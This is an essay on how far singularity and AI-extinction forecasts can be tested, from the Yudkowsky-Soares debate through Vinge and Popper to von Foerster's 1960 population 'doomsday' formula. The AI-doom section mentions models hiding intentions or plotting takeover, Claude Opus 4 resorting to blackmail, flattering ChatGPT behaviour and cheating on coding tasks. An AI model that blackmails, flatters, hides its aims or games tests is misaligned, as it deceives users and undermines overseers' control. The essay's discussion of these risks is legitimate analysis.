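Unlike "there will be a singularity", a firm prediction that everyone will be dead by 2035 can be proved wrong but not right, because only survivors could check it. Any list of past extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures, whether the danger was large or small, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Betting on extinction is also difficult because a pessimist who wins cannot collect. To solve this, the sceptic can pay at once and the pessimist can repay a larger sum if people are still alive at the deadline.

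### How much a result can settle

Most careful forecasters give probabilities, which can't be strictly refuted even without these obstacles. A 60 percent forecast, for example, is consistent with the event happening or not. But the result can still favour one forecaster over another, and the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that result measures by how much.

Suppose forecaster A gives the singularity a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030 and forecaster B gives it 10 percent. If it happens by then, the odds shift towards A by 60/10, or 6 to 1. If it does not, the odds shift towards B by 90/40, or 2.25 to 1, because B gave that result 90 percent and A gave it 40 percent. A reader who had trusted both equally would then have 86 percent confidence in A after a singularity, or 69 percent confidence in B without one.

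| Forecasts for the end of 2030 | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% against 10% | 6 to 1 for the higher forecast | 2.25 to 1 for the lower |
| 60% against 50% | 1.2 to 1 for the higher | 1.25 to 1 for the lower |
| 99% against 10% | 9.9 to 1 for the higher | 90 to 1 for the lower |
| "Some day" against "never" | "Never" is refuted | 1.0004 to 1 for "never" |

The last row needs an extra assumption, because "some day" gives no probability for any particular year. Spreading the probability evenly over 10,000 years gives the four years to the end of 2030 only 0.04 percent. If those years pass without a singularity, the "some day" forecaster loses almost no credibility, while the 99 percent forecaster loses nearly all of it.

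Vague definitions also weaken the test. If the wording is so loose that judges give the wrong verdict a fifth of the time, whatever happened, forecaster A should expect a verdict of "it happened" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 percent, and B should expect it with probability 26 percent. That verdict now favours A by only about 2.2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, and the opposite verdict favours B by 1.7 to 1.

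In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper wrote that comparing how testable theories are was more important and more realistic than asking whether a theory was falsifiable at all (passage reproduced in an online discussion started by Pelle, 2019, *Karl Popper*). A forecast that nobody can strictly refute may still be worth testing if a rival forecast predicts something very different.

### Is the case for AI doom unfalsifiable?

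In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will give AI systems preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that systems more powerful than people will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. All three cofounded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the book is right.

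Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory of unfriendly superintelligence that also makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems; they did not ask to see the superintelligence itself. They called a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet always found their theory compatible with the new facts.

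That charge is in tension with the rest of the essay. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If so, the theory does make a prediction about current systems, and the prediction is failing, so that part of the theory cannot also be too vague to test.

Yudkowsky and Soares do connect their theory to existing systems in the book's online appendix, where they argue that a theory of "alien drives" predicts cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering. Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. S.K. replies in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that almost no ordinary human would respond to a badly written instruction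 by playing MechaHitler, and adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a stranger case. Neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien, so each can cite the same incident as support.

It is also unclear how much the answer matters. A commenter on the copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. If that is right, proof that AI systems have human drives would refute one step in the book's argument but not its conclusion.

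The essay's argument about friendly behaviour is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares treat such behaviour as weak evidence, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness, since a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is weak because nobody trained the colleague to hand out cookies, and people have long experience of what colleagues are like. Friendly behaviour still counts for something, though. Suppose the theory of alien drives leads you to expect good behaviour in 95 percent of tests and a rival theory leads you to expect it in 99 percent. One friendly result favours the rival by only 1.04 to 1, while one bad result favours alien drives by 5 to 1. A hundred friendly results would favour the rival by about 60 to 1 if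 the tests were independent. Tests of a single model usually are not, because the same training shapes every answer. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably give more weight to the failures, but they must give the successes some weight too.

S.K. has a stronger reply about the missing plots. No existing model can survive without people or take over the world, so a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. The good behaviour of weak systems is therefore little evidence of what strong ones will do. But this also means that no decisive test is possible until a system is strong enough to take over, and by then a failure could be fatal. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts the charge of unfalsifiability for this reason. However well current models behave, a pessimist can say that future systems will be different or that the models are hiding their intentions. The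 post suggests that researchers might settle whether models are hiding their intentions by learning to read their internal workings, though it considers that a very high bar.

Barnett and colleagues dispute that the decisive test must come so late. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and compare them to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. Failures in that period would be visible and survivable. This part of the dispute is empirical, and both sides will learn more as systems become more capable.

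Defenders of the book also argue that a claim can be hard to check without being false. They are right, and Popper agreed. Being untestable is not evidence for or against a claim. One of Popper's examples was Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, which astronomers had no way to test at first but could test later. His other example, in the passage reproduced in Pelle's discussion, was the claim that some sequence of Latin verses, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, will summon the Devil. No observation could refute that claim, and Popper believed it was false.

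It does affect how confident anyone should be. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended logical arguments as legitimate tools when the relevant behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. They are legitimate, but a conclusion is no more certain than its premises. If a conclusion needs five independent steps that are each 90 percent likely, it is only 59 percent likely. Premises about which goals training produces are also empirical claims that need their own evidence.

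Yudkowsky has answered similar complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. This is sometimes true. For example, you can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom without predicting its path. But people are confident in that prediction because they have watched many marbles settle, and they have no comparable observations of superintelligence.

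The optimists' position has a similar weakness. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Each successful fix supports the claim that engineers will solve every serious problem in time, but refuting it would take a disaster they failed to prevent. Barnett and colleagues could offer a safer test by naming a current failure, such as cheating on coding tasks, and a date by which it will be rare. Yudkowsky and Soares could name the failures they expect to persist despite every fix.

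## Can anything be known about events beyond the threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die once machines far surpass people. In 1998 the writer Damien Broderick thought a singularity might instead let people rewrite their DNA and escape death. Neither view has much support if Vinge was right that people cannot foresee what much greater minds will do.

### Why greater minds are hard to predict

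Vinge ran into the problem as a writer of fiction. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, he recalls that he never wrote the sequel he had wanted to, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the magazine editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that a character has a brilliant idea, but cannot supply an idea the author is unable to think of.

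Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

This holds only where people cannot play perfectly. Most adults already know the best moves in noughts and crosses, so a superhuman mind could not surprise them with better ones. A commenter on the entry pointed out another exception, which is that a person with enough paper and patience could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and get every move right. This would take far too long to be useful, but since it is possible, the limit concerns what people can predict in the time they have.

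The claim that nobody can predict the exact moves is much weaker than the claim that nobody can know anything about the result, and only the second would rule out forecasts of paradise and extinction. Even then, ignorance would not make the two outcomes equally likely. Someone who considers only paradise and extinction might give each a probability of one half. Adding a third possibility, that the machines leave and ignore us, would cut each probability to a third, although nobody has learned anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that if nobody can anticipate what present actions will lead to, nobody has any reason to try to steer towards a good singularity.

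In the same 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that evolution, game theory and the familiar laws of physics would no longer be a guide to life after the singularity. He still called the singularity a good thing, because superintelligent beings would be better at working out what is good. He admitted that he could not be sure, and that they might take people apart for spare atoms. By 2025 he was predicting human extinction. Both forecasts needed a premise about what greater minds would want, which he could not have had if the future were truly unknowable.

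### Popper on future knowledge

Popper found a limit on prediction that does not depend on greater minds. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked historicism, his name for the approach to social science that aims to predict the course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, outlines his proof in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
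2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base such predictions.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

The argument depends on the second step, which Popper defended by arguing that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. For example, a physicist who predicted the whole theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then, rather than forecast its discovery.

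The economics magazine Mises Wire examines this step critically. The step needs a qualification, because people can sometimes estimate how fast discoveries will come even though they can't know the content of those discoveries in advance. Chip makers, for example, relied on Moore's law for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it going.

Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This limit differs from Vinge's. A superintelligence might foresee what people will discover, as a teacher can foresee what a pupil will work out next week, but it could not foresee its own discoveries, so part of the future would be hidden from it too.

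Popper wrote that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction, and that economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. The journalist Samuel Brittan thought that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", in a comment the publisher Routledge quotes on its page for the book. The philosopher Richard McDonough concludes, as Popper did, that the argument has a narrower reach, and defeats only certain forms of historicism. Sandberg (2021) also discussed where the critique goes too far, in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society.

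| Kind of forecast | Example | Does it survive Popper's argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prophecy | A history of the 2080s, including its main inventions | No, because the forecaster would have to know the inventions already |
| Conditional | If many machines compete for a fixed supply of electricity, its price will rise | Yes, if the stated conditions hold |
| Statistical | An insurer's estimate of how many customers will die next year | Yes, while the conditions behind the past figures last |
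| Physical limit | No machine will send a signal faster than light | Yes, unless present physics is wrong |

Statistical forecasts help little beyond the threshold, because nobody has data from earlier singularities. Conditional forecasts are more promising. Mises Wire notes that some defenders of Marx say he described tendencies and never made unconditional predictions. If they are right, Popper's argument against unconditional predictions does not apply to him.

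Predictions based on physical limits extend furthest into the future. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the 1998 discussion that people can learn a lot about what future technology cannot do without knowing what it will be. In 1982, for example, researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhuman minds could not reach, but warned that some barriers that seem immovable may be human misconceptions. Physical limits also only rule out possibilities. The speed of light restricts how quickly a superintelligence could spread through space, but it doesn't determine whether the superintelligence would treat people kindly.

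Popper's argument applies to events before the singularity as well as after it, because the date of the first superhuman machine also depends on discoveries nobody has yet made. Anyone who uses a strong version of the argument to dismiss forecasts of paradise or extinction must also dismiss Vinge's forecast that such a machine would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

### The 1998 exchange between Hanson and Vinge

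After Vinge replied to the invited comments, Hanson opened the 1998 discussion to everyone on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, from 6 to 20 September. Hanson wanted a single well-defined idea to criticise, because he found that discussions of the singularity usually turned into lists of possibilities.

In his own comment, Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and have general languages in which someone could explain a new idea to them. He thought the future gets gradually harder to foresee with distance, as usual, with no threshold beyond which nothing can be known. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

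Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while vast unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good intuition. He was confident in a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

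That mostly satisfied Hanson on knowability, so on 7 September he moved the dispute to timing. Most people would accept that our descendants could become very hard to imagine within a billion years, but Vinge thought superhuman AI would appear within decades and could transform the world a few years later. He reasoned by analogy that animals adapt mainly through natural selection, humans adapt much faster by trying out ideas in their heads, and machines would do this faster still.

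Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although brains had not become any faster. He also pointed out that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in economic growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have been too weak to make a difference. That is possible, but the analogy then depends on a threshold that nobody had specified.

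On 16 September Vinge reduced his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress and that it would make further progress harder to understand. He left the form of the world afterwards "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up, replying that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

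Yudkowsky, who considered Vinge's idea correct, had already conceded part of this criticism. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted on the list, he wrote that a debate would need "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Hanson's charge was a little harsh, because Vinge had ranked several scenarios by likelihood, with a very fast takeoff first and no singularity at all second. But Vinge gave no probabilities and called such betting foolish. The mild claim that survived the exchange is easy to accept because it is so weak. It neither supports nor rules out a forecast of paradise or extinction.

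### Selection and economics

Other participants suggested that familiar principles might still constrain minds that nobody could understand in detail. Finney compared people facing posthumans to insects facing people. A butterfly knows nothing about human thought, but it avoids large animals, which is often the right response when a person approaches. Lice and cockroaches have lived off humans successfully. Finney thought reasoning from selection and evolution might give people similarly crude but useful knowledge of posthumans.

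The argument from selection requires only that minds can copy themselves and pass on their tendencies. Suppose 1 percent of machine minds put more effort into copying themselves, so that their numbers grow by 2 percent a year while the rest grow by 1 percent. The faster-growing group would make up half the population after about 466 years. If the rates were 200 and 100 percent, it would take about 11 years. An observer can predict this without understanding what any of the machines are thinking.

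Bostrom made a similar point about economics. If many independent agents compete, an observer could predict some of their behaviour by assuming that they act rationally. He suspected, though, that there might be only one such agent, which would have no competitors to constrain it and could stop others from copying themselves. Yudkowsky questioned whether there would be conflicting goals or scarce resources. These forecasts therefore apply only to a world of many competing minds, and the theory of selection cannot show that such a world will come about.

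Bostrom also proposed that the values of the first superintelligence would determine much of what followed. If its creators gave it their values without making a serious mistake, people could learn about the distant future by asking who would build it and what they wanted. Researchers can investigate those questions, but they would still be uncertain about whether the creators would make such a mistake.

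### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky later developed a more precise alternative to total ignorance, called "Vingean uncertainty." As a program grows more capable, an observer becomes less able to predict its exact actions but more confident about their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. He still expects Kasparov to win. This makes his belief that Kasparov is stronger testable, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it.

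Arbital adds a second thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. An imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of the game's outcome should be very different. Suppose you always give a total of 5 percent to moves that are blunders, because you can't recognise them. RandomBlue has only a 13 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder (0.95⁴⁰), whereas Deep Blue avoids most blunders by checking the consequences of its moves.

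An unexpected move by Deep Blue also suggests that you missed something and will lose sooner, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a bad random choice that improves your chances.

Predicting a winner differs from predicting that a marble will settle at the bottom of a bowl. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* discussed a similar case, a pinball. You can predict where it will end up because it tends to roll downhill at every point, without assuming it has a goal. If someone blocks the hole, the ball stops somewhere else. Yudkowsky's example was a friend driving him to the airport. The friend will take another road if one is closed, so Yudkowsky can predict the destination without knowing the route.

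A passenger can predict that his friend will drive him to the airport because he knows the friend wants him to catch the flight. If the friend secretly meant to kidnap him, the friend would drive him somewhere else just as skilfully. The rules of chess define winning, but no rule fixes what a superintelligence would want. Forecasters of paradise assume that it would want what is good for people, and forecasters of extinction assume that it would not, but the chess example supports neither assumption.

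Arbital's partial answer is that some methods serve many goals. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it carried electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a forecaster might expect a superintelligence to gather energy whatever its goals were. This adds to our knowledge, but it doesn't show how much energy the superintelligence would take or whether it would leave enough for people.

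Predicting the winner also requires a record of the players' strength. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, as a commenter on Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out, so someone who relied on that result would have wrongly picked Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won that six-game match by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*.

Chess players have played enough games for their strength to be estimated from their results. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 percent. Nobody has a rating for a superintelligence competing with humanity. Even a reliable rating would not account for the starting position. A grandmaster who begins without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur, and an AI that still depended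 on people for its electricity and chips would also start at a disadvantage.

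## What happened to the 1960 forecast of a singularity in 2026?

Few singularity forecasts include both a date and a formula that anyone can check. One that did came due on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* on 4 November 1960 as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They studied human population rather than machines, fitting a hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of estimates, and found that the population would become infinite in late 2026.

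About 8.3 billion people were alive in autumn 2026, according to the United Nations figure in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). An infinite population was always impossible, but the formula also gives a population for every year before 2026, so we can check how long it worked and why it stopped working.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

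Von Foerster and his co-authors started with the simplest model of a population. If N is the number of people and t is the time in years, then

dN/dt = a · N

where a is the yearly number of births per person minus the yearly number of deaths per person. The authors called a the "productivity" of the population. If it stays constant, growth is exponential.

Biologists often assume that a falls as a population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. That assumption leads to the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and as these strengthen, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at producing food and avoiding hazards, so a would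 rise with N:

a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are positive constants that have to come from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

Integrating shows that N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line, as (a₀/k) · (t₀ − t), and reaches zero at a date t₀. At that date N itself must be infinite. Solving for N gives the doomsday formula:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

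When k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

### Fitting two thousand years of estimates

The authors found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding some that seemed merely to copy others. They chose the three constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
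- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical error of the fitted curve was about 7 percent.

The decimal 0.87 does fall in the middle of November. *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the centre of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday, according to the *Science* news story reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the exact day was a joke, and pointed to the error band of five and a half years (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026)). That band runs from May 2021 to May 2032, so the date alone does not yet rule out the forecast, but the formula has already gone wrong in other ways.

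"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also argued that its date didn't depend on the latest data. It claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own error at about ten years. The errors shrink partly because doomsday was getting closer. As a share of the time remaining, they are roughly 24, 26, 14 and 15 percent.

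Newer population estimates cast doubt on the earlier examples. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the data back to 10,000 BCE and found that this hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, the population followed a slower curve that pointed to a singularity in the year 3130. The comparison is rough because Yakovenko used a slightly different formula. Still, an adviser to Elizabeth I using those estimates might have missed 2026 by 1,100 years.

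Von Foerster and his co-authors reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is true in calendar years counted from the birth of Christ, but the extrapolation is much longer when measured in population doublings. By their formula, the population had doubled not quite five times between the birth of Christ and 1960, and it would double another five times by the end of 2024.

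They also had some fun extrapolating backwards. The formula puts a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that their assumption about communication would lose some of its meaning that far back. So they knew that a curve could fit two thousand years of data and still give nonsense outside the period in which its assumptions held.

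The good fit showed that world population had grown faster than exponentially. It was weaker evidence for the theory about coalitions, because other causes could produce the same curve, and it couldn't show that the cause, whatever it was, would last. The forecast used world totals to smooth out local differences, which may have hidden an early sign of the slowdown that later spread to most of the world. Birth rates in some rich countries had fallen long before 1960.

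### How long the formula worked

The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates. As a benchmark, the last column shows a simpler forecast that could have been made in 1960, in which the population grows from 3.02 billion at the 1950s rate of about 1.9 percent a year.

| Year | Doomsday formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Constant 1.9% growth (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
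| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

In 1975 the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted, by more than the 7 percent error typical of the original fit. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study of long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of population growth at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula gives 1.7 percent.

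The formula's figure for 1995 is very accurate because its curve crossed the curve of the UN estimates around then. Between 1975 and 1995, the formula has the population growing at an average of 2.4 percent a year, while the UN estimates imply about 1.7 percent. The formula started out too low, so its excessive growth reduced the error for two decades and then made the figures increasingly too high.

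This explains why people date the failure differently. The historian Alan MacEachern told *Newsweek* that the formula started to become less accurate around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says it worked until the 1990s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says a growing divergence was evident from the late 1970s. Total population figures showed little wrong with the formula before the mid-1990s, but the growth rate gave good reason to give up on it much earlier.

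In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the formula would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but it stayed within about 12 percent of the UN figures for four decades. A forecast of constant growth (last column) did as well in 1995 and better in the other three years, without any theory of coalitions. The acceleration that made the paper remarkable therefore did not improve its forecasts after 1960.

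Other critics noted that the formula's growth rate would become biologically impossible before its predicted population became infinite. A population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, and the formula's doubling time fell below nine months in May 2025. The real minimum is even longer, since only about half of people can become pregnant.

The range of possible dates was also wider than the published error band suggests. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose work Yakovenko describes, later fitted data up to 2000 using three different singularity years. The exponent k was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. A small change in the exponent therefore moves the predicted date by a decade, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* records published values from 0.7 to 1. The original margin of 5.5 years covered the scatter of the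 data around one curve, but not the possibility that the curve would stop applying.

### "If it grows as it has grown"

The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity on the date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia [sic]." Read strictly, this is a mathematical claim that the population becomes infinite if the growth law holds until t₀, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it.

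As with any hyperbolic formula, t₀ is also the latest date by which the growth law had to fail. That is a real prediction, and it was correct, but it leaves out almost everything a government would want to know. It would have been correct whether growth slowed at 4 billion people because parents wanted smaller families or at 40 billion because of famine and war.

Some of the 1960 paper's claims can be tested. It said that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years, and it concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations. Earlier pessimists had expected population to outgrow the food supply, but the paper said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death". The food forecast has held up fairly well so far. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, cites UN figures showing that people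 waste more than a billion meals a day while hunger still affects over 783 million people, so the remaining problem is not simply a shortage of food.

The authors' own expectations are harder to establish. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some form of self-regulation to keep the population within bounds. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Rocha discussed the 1960 paper with him and recalls that he wanted to show that a model with fixed rules was hopeless for a self-regulating system, and to get people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

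The paper reads more like a warning than a forecast that people will control population growth. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, and says that people can take control of their numbers. But it calls the task extraordinarily difficult and predicts that it will get harder. It also mocks optimists for hoping that something, somehow, will stop the race to self-destruction.

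Von Foerster's papers do not settle whether the article was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that von Foerster and his co-authors had at first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, and that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the article in public without ever saying it was a joke. He wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was meant as a joke. He never wrote about human demography again.

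Cohen complains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but not of the whole paper, because its final section is about how to reduce family size.

In *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall called the failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances", as quoted by Slashdot. The lesson is sound, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. In 1960 the acceleration appeared to have lasted two thousand years, which was some reason to think it was normal.

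### Why people stopped filling the curve

The paper estimated that holding the population steady would mean halving the birth rate, so that the average family had slightly more than two children. According to Hart's figures, yearly births have since fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and women now have about 2.2 children each, down from about five in 1960. This happened without a world authority installing a peoplo-stat. The population is still growing, partly because so many people are of childbearing age, and Hart gives a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

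One of the better forecasts of 1960 came from a pregnant housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who wrote to von Foerster that if women could have only the children they wanted, the population problem "would soon be regulated". MacEachern found her letter in the archive. She had identified a mechanism that the equation lacked, though better birth control was not the only cause of the slowdown in population growth. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, suggest that more education may have caused the change in growth that they date to around 1970.

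The dates of the last few doublings show the change without any curve fitting. World population took 48 years to double from 2 billion in 1926 to 4 billion in 1974. On a hyperbola with k = 1, the next doubling would have taken 24 years, the one after it 12, and all later doublings combined another 12, so the population would have become infinite in 2022. Instead, the next doubling also took 48 years, and the population reached 8 billion in 2022.

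Physicists have since revised the formula to include the slowdown. Yakovenko plots 1/N, which falls in a straight line towards zero if growth is hyperbolic, and finds that the line bends away from zero after 2000. His new curve fits the population record from 1700 to 2023 well. Instead of a singularity, it has a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062.

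The 1960 formula also fit the record it was based on, and the population is already growing too fast for the new forecast. In Yakovenko's data, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023, so his forecast allows growth of only about 24 million a year until the peak. Recent growth has been roughly three times that, and the UN's figure of 8.3 billion already exceeds his maximum, four years before the predicted peak. His curve uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference is too small to keep the population below his maximum for long.

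Zaccone and Trachenko use a more flexible equation, dy/dt = (y/τ) · e^(Ky), where y is the population relative to its starting value, τ sets the time scale and K determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as the population rises. The doomsday formula approximates this equation when K is positive. But they have to change K from 0.072 to −0.032 to describe growth after 1970. The equation can describe the slowdown with the new value, but it doesn't explain why K changed or predict the next change.

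They still offer new dates. If growth returned to its earlier pattern, the population could explode as early as 2053. If some crisis instead suddenly lowered the number of people the Earth can support to 2 billion, the population would halve by 2064. Like the 1960 forecast, these claims are conditional, so how seriously to take the dates depends on how likely the conditions are.

### Did the acceleration move to the economy?

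In von Foerster's feedback loop, more people invent more technology, and better technology supports more people. Falling birth rates broke the second link, but the first could still hold. If it does, the acceleration might show up in what people produce.

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the economy had also been heading for a singularity. For most of history, the time world output took to double kept shrinking, on a path that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking. Alexander thought both singularities had the same cause. Extra wealth used to become extra food, then extra people, some of whom had new ideas. Once wealthier parents chose smaller families, wealth mainly bought machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but "can't invent things". He labelled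 the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

This explanation accounts for a lot with very little, but its date is a problem. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, so the acceleration there had ended by roughly 1870. World output could keep accelerating for longer because poorer countries were catching up and their populations were growing. Davidson agrees that falling birth rates help explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth, but there was no single year in which growth stopped heading towards a singularity.

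*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains how the two fit together. New ideas seem to get harder to find, so a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth. On this account, even ordinary exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, and growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people. Alexander expected growth to continue at a constant rate more or less forever without this feedback. But if the population peaks this century, the same theory implies that growth will eventually slow unless a larger share of people go into research or something other than people does the research.

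Alexander suggested that AI could restart the loop if money could buy more machine researchers, as it once in effect bought more human ones. Observers can check for this mechanism, but they cannot use the old curve to predict when it will start, because centuries of data about families and farms do not measure how quickly AI can do research.

Roodman tested the idea of accelerating output with much better statistics than von Foerster had used. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each living on the equivalent of $400 a year, for a world output of $1.6 billion, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He built a model in which random shocks such as plagues and wars push growth away from a smooth curve and affect everything that follows. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories.

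Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable, but in his model it is still all but inevitable. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that no explosion ever happens. That last number is not a realistic probability, because Roodman states that his calculations leave out any doubt about whether the model has the right structure. That was the doubt that mattered most in 1960. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the same model gives a median explosion date of 1527.

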